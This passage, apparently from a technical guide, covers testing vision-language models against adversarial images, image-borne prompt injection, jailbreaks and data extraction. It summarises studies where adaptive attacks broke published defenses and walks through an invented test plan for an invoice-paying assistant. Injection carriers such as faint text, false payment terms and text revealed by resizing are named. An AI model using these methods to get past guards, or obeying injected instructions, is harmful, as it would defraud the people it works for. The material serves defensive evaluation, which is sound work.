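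| Image preprocessing | The submitted file, any resizing, cropping or compression, and the image the model received |
| Reply settings | Temperature, other sampling limits, reasoning effort and maximum length |
| Randomness | Seeds for choosing goals, running the attack and generating replies |
| Computing setup | Software versions, hardware and numerical precision |
| Attempts | Every input and reply in order, including failures, and the stopping rule |
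| Judge | Version, prompt, threshold, error rates and treatment of missing verdicts |

A fixed seed or a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. Chouldechova and colleagues used a setting that should always choose the most likely next token, yet the same prompt sometimes produced different text. They suspect the cause was splitting the model across several processors and using a low-precision number format.

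Reply settings such as temperature also affect what a success rate means. Tan and colleagues used a temperature near zero to make models from different companies comparable. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models, because that is closer to what users get. A firm deciding whether to deploy a model should test it at the settings the firm will use.

How missing verdicts are handled can also change the ASR. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* excludes replies that have no judge label. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) uses three judges and breaks ties with the lowest score, including when a judge refuses to answer. If 20 of 100 replies are judged successful and 10 have no verdict, excluding those 10 gives an ASR of 22%, while counting them as failures gives 20%.

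Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the logs of earlier studies lacked the detail they needed. If a study saves every model reply, other researchers can apply a better judge or count only first attempts without attacking the model again.

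## Why one attack and one model do not establish robustness

If an altered invoice makes the model read €7,480, the model has a weakness, regardless of later test results. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget, found nothing on one system. Readers who see a success rate near zero therefore always need to know what else the tester tried.

### Combining attacks

Worst-case robust accuracy counts an input as safe only if the model still answers correctly under every attack the tester ran on it. Suppose a model reads 100 clean invoices correctly, and three attacks each break 20 of them. Measured with any one attack, robust accuracy is 80%. But suppose each attack breaks 10 invoices that neither of the others breaks, and each pair of attacks has another 5 in common. Together the three attacks break 30 + 15 = 45 invoices, so robust accuracy is at most 55%.

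The three success rates alone could not have shown this. Worst-case accuracy would have been 80% if the attacks had all broken the same invoices, and 40% if they had all broken different ones, so the tester has to keep the result for each invoice. Average success rates can also rank two models wrongly. Suppose the same attacks each break 25 invoices on a second model, but always the same 25. Each attack succeeds more often against the second model, but that model's worst-case accuracy is 75%, so an attacker who can try all three would break more invoices on the first.

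Adding an attack can only lower the figure, so it helps to report how many invoices the latest attack broke that the earlier ones had not. If a fourth attack breaks ten new ones, a fifth would probably break others. If it breaks none, a different kind of attack may still succeed, since four gradient searches with the same loss can all fail for the same reason.

For images, the choice of attack can matter more than the budget. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared transfer attacks that try to make a model describe one photograph as if it were another. Using the same three CLIP encoders and ε = 16/255, the earlier M-Attack succeeded 36.2% of the time, averaged over ten frontier models, and their own O-Attack succeeded 77.1% of the time. A tester who ran only M-Attack would have missed more than half of the failures that O-Attack found.

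### Defenses that failed a second test

In the largest demonstration, which was on text, Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defenses that had mostly looked secure in their developers' own tests. For each defense, they chose the attack they expected to work best.

| How the defense works | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
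| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker should not know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, 95% |

The benchmark's own fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The table shows that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks barely predicted how often an adaptive attacker could succeed. It doesn't rank the defenses, because the tasks and attacks differ from row to row.

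Information about how the MELON defense worked raised the success rate of an automated attack, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the changes, from 76% to 95%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the people in the team's online attack competition collectively succeeded in 100%. The collective figure counts a scenario as a success if any of the hundreds of participants succeeded, so a typical participant working alone would presumably have done worse.

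A test can also be too narrow in its goals. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, retested StruQ and a similar defense, SecAlign. The developers had relied mainly on one injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase, and had reported success rates of 4% and 0% for optimized attacks. Jia and colleagues injected a variety of exam questions instead. The standard gradient attack, GCG, then succeeded 88% of the time against StruQ and 72% against SecAlign. Adapting it to the defenses raised the rates to 100% and 88%. Most of the weakness therefore appeared before anyone adapted the attack, simply because the goals had changed. (These optimized attacks covered only 25 cases, so the rise from 72% to 88% is four cases.)

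Adapting the attack mattered more for a detector called Attention Tracker. On one benchmark, it detected every injected prompt from a standard attack but missed up to 96% when the attack's search also optimized for a lower detector score.

### A defense that held, and what that means

Some newer defenses use a separate program that checks each action the model proposes against a policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids, without trying to recognize attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers have tested these defenses mostly on fixed attacks, as earlier developers did with defenses that were later broken.

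The proposed protocol for a better test assumes an attacker who knows the policy. The attacker optimizes text against the deployed system, fakes the labels that mark data as trusted, tricks users into approving actions, and probes for indirect leaks. The tester records the attack success rate, the share of ordinary tasks completed, how often the system asks the user for approval, and the extra computation.

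The team, from a company that builds agent-security tools, then ran part of this protocol on one such defense, Progent, with a small open model. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. A handwritten attack, designed to persuade the language model that updates Progent's policy, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

That last figure is weak evidence of robustness, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction made the agent less likely to follow it. The adaptive attack did better on banking tasks (3.7% against 1.9%) but worse on workplace-chat tasks (4.2% against 10.8%). Taking the stronger attack in each of the three applications gives an average of 4.8%, and counting every case where either attack succeeds would give at least that.

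In the third application, office tasks such as email and calendars, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so those cases can't show whether the defense works. On the other two, Progent lowered the standard attack's success rate from about 39% to 6%. Across all three, it also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The paper reports its negative result as it should, claiming only that the defense "held against this test" and listing what it did not try, including gradient attacks and attacks that use only permitted actions.

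### Do attacks transfer between models?

In 2024 there was good evidence that an attack built on someone else's model would fail on a firm's own model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) optimized images to make VLMs comply with harmful requests, using more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model it was built for, but almost none worked on any other, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Building an image on eight models at once did not help.

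Attacks transferred strongly only between nearly identical models. An image optimized against eight close relatives of a target usually broke the target almost completely. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable attacks. They suspected that an image gives the search so much freedom that it finds a pattern specific to the attacked models, and that tighter constraints might help attacks transfer.

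Later work supports that suspicion. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built one image using a single 7B model. They required the image to work when moved, rotated or resized, penalized abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and rewarded replies with the right meaning rather than one exact wording. On five other open models, the attack succeeded on 52.2% of requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, compared with 6.0% for the same requests without the attack.

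Only part of that increase comes from the image, because the attack also includes a typed prompt that pushes the model to comply. Cui and colleagues measured the parts separately on four of the five models. Plain requests succeeded about 6% of the time, the typed prompt alone about 26%, and the full attack 58%. On LLaVA-1.6, the typed prompt alone reached 91% and the image added two points, while on Qwen2.5-VL the image raised the rate from 0.4% to 36%. On three small closed models, the full attack reached 32.3%, compared with 20.0% for plain requests, but the image's share of that increase is unknown.

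*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that images optimized for one encoder "transfer broadly to unseen VLMs". Its headline rate of 52.8% on commercial models needs the same caution, because it comes from a combined attack that also hides the request in a typed task and evades filters.

These results look contradictory until their conditions stand side by side.

| | Goal | Built on | Limit on the image | Result on other models |
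|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | A harmful reply | One or eight whole VLMs | Each pixel free to take any value | Little or none, except on near copies |
| Cui and colleagues | A harmful reply | One whole VLM | Smooth, and effective when moved or rotated | 52% on open models, 32% on closed ones |
| Nie and colleagues | A wrong description | Three encoders | ε = 16/255 | 77% on frontier models |

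The attacker's goal probably matters most. An attacker who wants a wrong description only needs to make the encoder represent a different scene, which the rest of the VLM then describes as it was trained to. A harmful reply is harder to get because the image has to push the language model toward something it learned to refuse, and it has to do so through a projector the attacker has never seen.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple model to explain why the projector could be a barrier to transfer. Let a network's output be w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. A second network can compute the same output from a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), with weights Qᵀw. Any change to x then affects both networks equally, but a change δ made directly to the representation shifts the first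 output by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ. If the rotation is random and the representation has H dimensions, the δ that most harms the first network has on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the second. For H = 4,096 that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help as to harm.

They argue that text is a shared input for VLMs, whereas an image acts more like a change to the representation, because each model's projector converts it differently. In their tests, no two VLMs represented images similarly just after the projector. When they attacked that point directly, bypassing the encoder and projector, the attacks did transfer. This account fits well as an explanation of why unconstrained jailbreak images failed to transfer, but it is too strong as a general rule that images don't transfer, since the two 2026 attacks in the table transferred by changing only pixels and typed text.

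Attack success also depends on the number of source models and the perturbation budget. On six frontier models, O-Attack's success rate fell from 81.4% with three source encoders to about 60% with one, and from 81.4% at ε = 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255. Across 24 models, its success rate ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6. M-Attack had succeeded on Seed 2.0 only 12.6% of the time, so the model that looked safest under the older attack failed on about half the images under the newer one.

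### Every update makes a new system

An update can make stored attacks fail without making the model any safer. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an adversarial image against a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tried the image on later versions of the same model. On their measure of harmful helpfulness, the original version scored about 87.5% with the image. The version trained for three passes scored about 40%, not far above the 30% the model scored with no attack. Yet direct attacks succeeded against every model they tried in fewer than 500 gradient steps. A developer who retested only the old image would therefore have seen a large improvement, even though a new attack on the updated model would probably have shown none.

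Changes to the preprocessing or the guard have similar effects. A different resizing step can remove a perturbation or leave it intact, and a new guard threshold changes which requests reach the model. After such a change, the tester should first replay the stored attacks, which takes little compute and catches old weaknesses that have returned. The tester should then run the search again on the changed system, because only a new search can support a new claim of robustness.

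### From one kind of stress to another

Protection carries over best where two attacks use the same mechanism. The hardened encoder FARE stopped some of the perturbations that made LLaVA write an attacker's chosen text. Optimized jailbreak images work in much the same way, so FARE could plausibly offer some protection against them too. Different tasks can also share a weakness. The perturbations that Nie and colleagues designed to cause wrong descriptions also lowered accuracy on visual questions from 60.7% to 16.1%. When the team applied their method to unsafe pictures, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. An encoder that resisted such changes would help with image description, visual question answering and unsafe-image detection.

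Other evidence suggests that robustness on one test does not carry over to others. Hardened encoders did worse than standard ones on difficult natural photographs, and adversarial training made some image classifiers leak more about their training data. Even among jailbreaks, the guard that stopped most attacks using distracting pictures stopped almost none that disguised the request.

There is reason to expect that making an encoder read reliably under attack will not help against printed instructions. The attack works when the model reads the page correctly, and such an encoder also reads the attacker's instruction reliably.

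Action policies have the opposite gap. A rule that allows payments only to accounts in the firm's records blocks payment to a false supplier account, whatever led the model to use it. The rule does not help if the model misreads €1,480 as €7,480 and pays the right account. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems also do not stop harmful text, such as a misleading summary. A report should therefore give a result for each kind of stress and leave the entry blank where nobody ran the test.

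### What a certificate covers

Nobody can test everything. At ε = 8/255, the number of permitted versions of a single 336 × 336 image has more than 400,000 digits. But a tester can refute a robustness claim or find the weaker of two systems without complete coverage, and a mathematical proof can sometimes cover every permitted version of an image at once.

Randomized smoothing is the best-known method of this kind for large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

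R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The guarantee holds against every attack within that distance, including attacks that nobody has invented, however much computation they use.

The guarantee covers only a short distance. Suppose σ is 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A first batch of noisy copies suggests a total of €1,480, and 1,000 fresh copies all give the same total. The tester can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, so R is about 0.62. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Covering every change allowed by ε = 8/255 would take a radius of 18.3. That would require noise with a standard deviation of about 7.4, which would make the invoice unreadable. The system also needs about 1,000 model calls per page.

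Other limits come from the VLM itself. The method needs answers that software can sort into fixed categories. An invoice total qualifies, but a judge must first classify a paragraph of advice, and the certificate then covers the judge's verdict rather than whether the advice is harmful. A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. The certificate also doesn't cover a rotated page, a printed instruction, or a jailbreak in which the user may submit any picture.

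Certificates and attacks are still useful together, because certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound. If a smoothed system has certified correct answers for 30 of 100 invoices, and attacks within the same L2 budget break 45, its robust accuracy on those invoices is between 30% and 55%, whereas the attacks alone would leave the lower bound at zero.

### A claim that the evidence can support

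"Our invoice reader is robust to adversarial images" goes beyond anything a test could show. A supportable claim names the system, the attacks, their budgets, the date and the resulting bound. For an invented test of 200 invoices, it might read:

> In November 2026, we tested version 3.2 of the invoice reader, including its resizing step and guard model. We ran white-box gradient attacks with five restarts, a transfer attack built on three encoders, and a search limited to 500 queries per invoice. Each attack could change pixel values in the submitted file by at most 8/255. The invoice reader gave the correct total under every attack on 110 of 200 invoices. We estimate that its robust accuracy on similar invoices is at most 62%, allowing for sampling error. We have no certified lower bound, and we did not test printed instructions, jailbreaks or privacy attacks.

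The 62% is the upper end of a 95% interval around the measured 55%, and it applies only to version 3.2.

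## A complete test plan, worked through

Suppose the firm with the €1,480 invoice has grown to 400 suppliers and 12,000 invoices a year. A vendor offers it an assistant that reads photographed invoices and schedules payments. The assistant consists of a payment tool, a guard model and an open 7-billion-parameter VLM that the vendor fine-tuned on clients' invoices. The firm, the assistant and all their figures and test results are invented.

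The firm must decide whether the assistant may schedule payments without a person's approval and which of two guards to buy. It should write down both questions before choosing any test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, gives the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), because the purpose of an evaluation shapes every later choice.

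### Assets, harms and attackers

The firm wants to protect its money, its suppliers' bank details and its ability to pay on time. The threat model has one row for each kind of stress.

| Category | Who causes the failure, and the harm | Knowledge and access | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | An employee with a shaky hand; the firm pays the wrong amount | None needed | Nothing on purpose |
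| Optimized perturbation | A supplier who emails an image file; the firm overpays | Full weights, in case the vendor's version leaks | Pixel values in the file |
| Image-borne prompt injection | A supplier; the money goes to another account | The open base model and the guard's design; one submission per invoice | The whole printed page, but not the employee's request |
| Jailbreak | An employee; other firms receive forged invoices | Replies only; 20 attempts | The image and the typed text |
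| Extraction | A user at another client of the vendor; bank details leak | Replies only | Their own images and questions |

In every injection test, the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice, because asking it only to read the invoice would understate the risk. Narisetty and colleagues attributed the zero success rate in their office suite partly to read-only requests.

### How many invoices the decision needs

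The firm expects about 20 invoices a year with injected instructions, and each successful attack would cost it €6,000 on average. It can accept losing €1,200 a year this way, so the highest acceptable success rate is 1,200 / (20 × 6,000), or 1%.

By the 3/n rule given earlier, showing that the true rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure (exactly 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%). The firm uses one invoice from each of 300 suppliers, because ten invoices with the same layout would provide little more evidence than one.

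Even an assistant well within the limit can easily fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.3% would get through 299 trials without a failure only 41% of the time. The firm could allow one failure, but it would then need 473 trials. It has to choose one of these rules before testing starts. If it planned 299 trials and added 174 more only after seeing one failure, an assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

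A stricter limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the largest test suite reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) had 2,100. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to use fewer trials for fine-tuned text models by artificially making the failure more common, measuring the increased rate and estimating the original rate from it. That estimate depends on extrapolation, so the firm counts failures directly instead.

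### The budget

These are the limits for testing the assistant with one guard. A PFLOP is 1,000 TFLOPs.

| Category | Limit on the image | Calls to the assistant | Computation (PFLOPs) | People's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | Photos as they arrive | 1,000 | 21 | 25 |
| Optimized perturbation | ε = 8/255 on the submitted file | 41,200 | 13,500 | 40 |
| Injection | Anything a printer can produce; legibility recorded | 51,200 | 4,200 | 80 |
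| Jailbreak | None | 20,000 | 420 | 80 |
| Extraction | None | 4,300 | 90 | 15 |
| Other harmless inputs | Unaltered | 2,300 | 48 | 10 |
| Total | | 120,000 | about 18,300 | 250 |

At an assumed 1,500 tokens per invoice, a call takes about 21 TFLOPs and a gradient step about 42. The white-box attack on 200 invoices, with five restarts of 300 steps each, takes 300,000 gradient steps and accounts for most of the total. The injection row includes 150,000 calls to the open base model, which the supplier can practice on without being detected.

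At the GPU speed assumed earlier, all this takes about 13 hours. The 250 hours of people's time cost far more, so the tester should look for savings in labeling before search.

### Controls and held-out invoices

The tester sets aside 100 suppliers for developing attacks and keeps the other 300 for the final test. Splitting by supplier prevents an attack from being tested on the same layout it was tuned to. Goel and colleagues describe a similar split for AILuminate's safety benchmark, which has a practice set and a hidden official set.

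Each category gets its own control:

- For natural corruption, 550 clear photos accompany 250 flawed ones.
- For perturbations, each of the 200 invoices also gets five copies with random noise of the same norm.
- For injections, each of the 300 held-out invoices appears with a harmless statement, a harmless command, a stored attack and a newly adapted attack.
- For jailbreaks, 100 goals appear in the four versions described earlier, typed and pictured, with and without the attack.
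- For extraction, the vendor plants 1,000 canaries like those described earlier before fine-tuning. The tester also asks 300 harmless questions about a client's own records.

The remaining harmless inputs are 2,000 ordinary invoices and 300 questions that only sound dangerous. The tester also runs the held-out attacks with no guard.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the tester is limited to 2,000 calls for one version of the jailbreak test, and single attempts succeed 10% of the time. The variance of one result is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Suppose 0.06 of this variance comes from differences between goals and 0.03 from differences between attempts at the same goal. With N goals and m attempts at each, the standard error of the average single-attempt rate is √(0.06/N + 0.03/(Nm)).

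| Goals × attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 × 1 | 0.7 points |
| 400 × 5 | 1.3 points |
| 100 × 20 | 2.5 points |

Testing more goals gives a more precise single-attempt rate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same on exam questions, where asking each one three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation based on a pilot. But the firm's employee can try 20 times, and only the last design measures what happens over those attempts, so the firm accepts its larger error for jailbreaks. For injections, the supplier gets one submission, so the firm uses the final calls on different invoices.

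A few repeats are still useful for checking consistency. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran 880 coding tasks once and repeated 220 of them. This narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%, compared with assigning the same 1,100 runs at random. The firm likewise repeats 200 of its 800 photos. The paper's interval covers a planned set of runs on known tasks, so the firm still needs an ordinary confidence interval for future invoices.

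The split between clear and flawed photos also comes from a pilot. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, which takes more samples from groups whose results vary more. In the pilot, the assistant read 95% of clear photos and 80% of flawed ones correctly, which gives standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.40. Clear photos make up 80% of the firm's traffic. Multiplying each standard deviation by its group's share of traffic gives about 0.17 and 0.08, so clear photos get roughly 69% of the 800 places, or 550. The rule is unsafe for rare failures, because a group with no failures in the pilot would have a standard deviation of zero and get no more samples.

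Unlike adding goals, adding attack types finds failures that a single attack would miss no matter how often the tester ran it. The tester has 50,000 calls for developing injections and uses 16,000 of them on a pilot, with 100 calls per carrier on each of 40 development invoices.

| Carrier, in the order chosen | Invoices broken | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| False payment terms in ordinary print | 9 | 9 |
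| Text that appears after resizing | 3 | 3 |
| Faint text | 5 | 1 |
| Optimized pixels | 2 | 0 |

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) divides a query budget among attacks greedily, adding at each step whatever most improves the combined attack. Following that idea, the tester gives 22,000 of the remaining 34,000 calls to printed terms and 8,000 to resizing. Faint text broke more invoices than resizing but ranks third because printed terms had already broken most of those invoices. The last two carriers keep 2,000 calls each because, even after no new breaks on 40 invoices, the true rate of new breaks could still be as high as 7%.

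### Adapting, judging and stopping

During development, the tester knows how the guard works and changes the attacks to get past it. Each search stops at its first success or after 500 calls. If the last 100 calls still produce successes on more than one development invoice, the tester doubles the limit. The tester logs every change and its effect, then freezes the method before opening the held-out set.

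For each held-out invoice, the tester tries all four carriers on the open base model, with 500 calls in total, and submits only the most promising version to the assistant. The supplier gets only one try per invoice, so counting a success by any of four submissions would give him three extra.

A rule can judge most results by comparing the drafted amount and account with the firm's records, but judging jailbreaks requires human reviewers. The judge for AILuminate's image track wrongly flagged 9.0% of harmless replies and missed 5.5% of harmful ones, although Goel and colleagues measured this on prompts without attacks. At that rate, 8,000 harmless replies would produce 720 false flags, and two reviewers spending two minutes each on every flag would need 48 hours in total. The benchmark's text judge, tested on attacked prompts, wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless replies, which would increase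 the total to 158 hours. The tester therefore measures the judge's errors during development, before setting the number of goals.

Money is better spent on several judges than on several rewordings of the judge's instructions. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate's safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, and a design with 120 times the cost cut it by only another 5%. The firm uses three judges from different companies and has people check every reply that any judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

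The tester runs all 300 held-out injections, even after one succeeds. Stopping at the first success would settle whether the assistant passes but give a poor estimate of how often it fails. Early stopping is safer when measuring clean utility. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough, which cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97%. The tool usually aims for an interval five percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish 0% from 1%. It requires an interval five times narrower for rates below 1%, but none of the nine main validation runs had a rate low enough to trigger that rule.

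### The results on one page

These are the invented results for the assistant with guard A.

| Category | Clean utility | Result under stress (95% interval) | Budget | FPR on harmless sets | Guard's share of refusals | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | 95% of clear photos read correctly | 80% of flawed photos read correctly (75–85%) | 250 flawed photos | Ordinary invoices 3%; flawed photos 4% | 71% | Handwriting |
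| Optimized perturbation | 95% read correctly | Robust accuracy at most 31% (25–38%) | ε = 8/255; 1,500 gradient steps and 200 queries per invoice | Noisy copies 3% | 100% | Printed perturbations |
| Injection | 93% of payments correct beside a harmless command | ASR 2.0% (0.8–4.4%) | Any printed page; 500 practice calls, one submission | Harmless statement 3%; harmless command 6% | 94% | Emails; documents of several pages |
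| Jailbreak | 88% of dangerous-sounding harmless questions answered | ASR 14% (8–22%); typed attack 11% | 100 goals, 20 attempts each | Dangerous-sounding questions 9% | 60% | Long conversations; other languages |
| Extraction | 96% of questions about own records answered correctly | 0.3% of canaries recovered (0.1–0.9%); 0 of 300 strings from other clients (at most 1%) | One guess per canary; ten tries per string | Questions about own records 1% | 35% | Membership inference; copying the model |

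The first decision depends on the injection rate. With guard A, six of 300 attacks succeeded. These results do not show that the rate is below 1%, so a person will have to approve payments to new accounts. Without a guard, 66 attacks succeeded, so guard A prevents most of the harm, but not enough to remove the need for approval.

The problems in the other rows need different fixes. The assistant read 92% of invoices correctly under all five noise patterns but at most 31% under attack, so the attacker's search causes most of the loss. The firm can prevent this attack by accepting only photos that employees take themselves. Three recovered canaries are far more than guessing would produce, so the model has memorized some invoices and the vendor should remove account numbers from its training data. The jailbreak results give no clear sign that pictures help the attacker, since chance could easily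 explain the difference between 14% and 11%.

### Choosing between two guards

Guard B lets more attacks through but raises fewer false alarms. Neither vendor allows buyers to change the threshold, so the firm can't compare the guards at the same FPR and has to compare their costs.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection ASR | 2% | 6% |
| FPR on ordinary invoices | 3% | 0.5% |
| Successful frauds a year, from 20 attempts | 0.4 | 1.2 |
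| False alarms a year, from 12,000 invoices | 360 | 60 |
| Annual cost if a fraud costs €6,000 | €4,200 | €7,500 |
| Annual cost if a fraud costs €1,000 | €2,200 | €1,500 |

Each false alarm costs €5 of an employee's time. If the assistant paid invoices on its own, a successful fraud would cost €6,000 and guard A would be cheaper. But the firm requires a person to approve new accounts. If that person catches five of every six frauds, the average loss falls to €1,000 and guard B becomes the better choice. The expected fraud loss with guard B is €1,200 a year, right at the firm's limit.

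Guard A prevents 0.8 more frauds a year than guard B but raises 300 more false alarms, so it is worth having only if one fraud costs more than 375 false alarms. That threshold is uncertain because the attack success rates (ASR) come from a sample of 300 invoices. Five attacks beat both guards, one beat only A and 13 beat only B, so the difference in ASR is likely between 1.6 and 6.4 points, and the threshold could be anywhere from about 230 to 940 false alarms. One fraud costs as much as 1,200 false alarms in the first case and 200 in the second. Both values are outside that range, so sampling error doesn't change the choice of A in the first case or B in the second.

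The number of attacks matters more. If the firm received five attacks a year instead of 20, guard B would be cheaper even at €6,000 per fraud. The firm can't measure this number in a laboratory, so it should revise its estimate as real attacks arrive.

### Why there is no overall score

The assistant's five main results would average about 79% if attack success rates and recovered canaries were converted into shares resisted. Suppose an update raised robust accuracy from 31% to 51% but also raised the injection rate from 2% to 12%. The average would rise by two points, although suppliers' attempts to steal through printed instructions would succeed six times as often. Any other set of weights would build in one firm's costs, and the example of the two guards shows how easily a change in costs can reverse a choice.

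NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), instead recommends plotting defenses on several measures at once. One defense is clearly better than another only if it improves at least one measure without worsening any other. Neither guard is clearly better by that standard, so the buyer has to decide which errors matter more.

### What to publish and when to test again

The firm and the vendor should publish the threat model, budgets, stopping rules, judge errors, full results table and the outcome of every attack on every numbered invoice. With those outcomes, a reader can recalculate the intervals and compare the guards. The firm and the vendor should withhold the working attack images and prompts, the held-out invoices, the canaries and anything that identifies a client. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each withheld file lets an auditor confirm later that nobody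 changed the file.

The firm should send the vendor the attacks privately before publishing the results. Goel and colleagues recommend following conventional computer security, where the owner usually has 30, 60 or 90 days to fix a flaw. They also withhold the names of the papers that supplied their attacks. The firm needn't withhold as much, because naming an attack's general type helps readers judge the test without giving anyone a working copy.

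Goel and colleagues list model updates, changes in the area of use and new classes of attack as reasons to retest. For the invoice assistant, these are the triggers:

- The vendor changes the model, image resizing, system prompt, guard or guard threshold.
- The assistant gains a new power, such as editing the supplier list.
- The firm starts receiving a new kind of invoice, for example in another language.
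- Researchers publish an attack that the test did not cover, or a real attack succeeds.
- False alarms rise unexpectedly. With guard B, the firm expects about five a month from 1,000 invoices, so more than 12 would justify an investigation.

For each retest, the tester uses both stored and new attacks and replaces any held-out invoices that the vendor has seen.

### How the plan compares with published standards

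Goel and colleagues' Minimal Artifact Set lists seven things an auditor should receive. The plan supplies the first four: a record of the benchmark's version and settings, details of the computing system, a log of runs with hashes, and results for each hazard with and without attack. The firm would have to add the three management records, which are an updated risk assessment, a justification of the chosen safeguards and minutes of the meeting that reviewed them. The list omits confidence intervals, attack budgets and false-positive rates, all of which were needed to choose between the two guards.

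Government guidance on running evaluations covers less of this. The International Network's guide explicitly leaves out red-team testing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on ordinary benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, is closer to this approach because it sets out four stages for building a test around an organization's own goals.

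Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy is most useful for finding omissions. It gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.038 for data extraction. Natural corruption has no code because the taxonomy excludes failures without an attacker. The index lists evasion, the category for optimized perturbations, under predictive AI but not generative AI, so someone testing a VLM has to check both lists.

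That check exposes two gaps. The plan has no test for attacks on availability, such as a printed instruction that makes the assistant perform a long task before answering, or an altered picture that sets off the guard. It also has no test for a poisoned base model, which matters because the vendor built its assistant on weights that someone else trained. The firm should add both to the "not tested" column.
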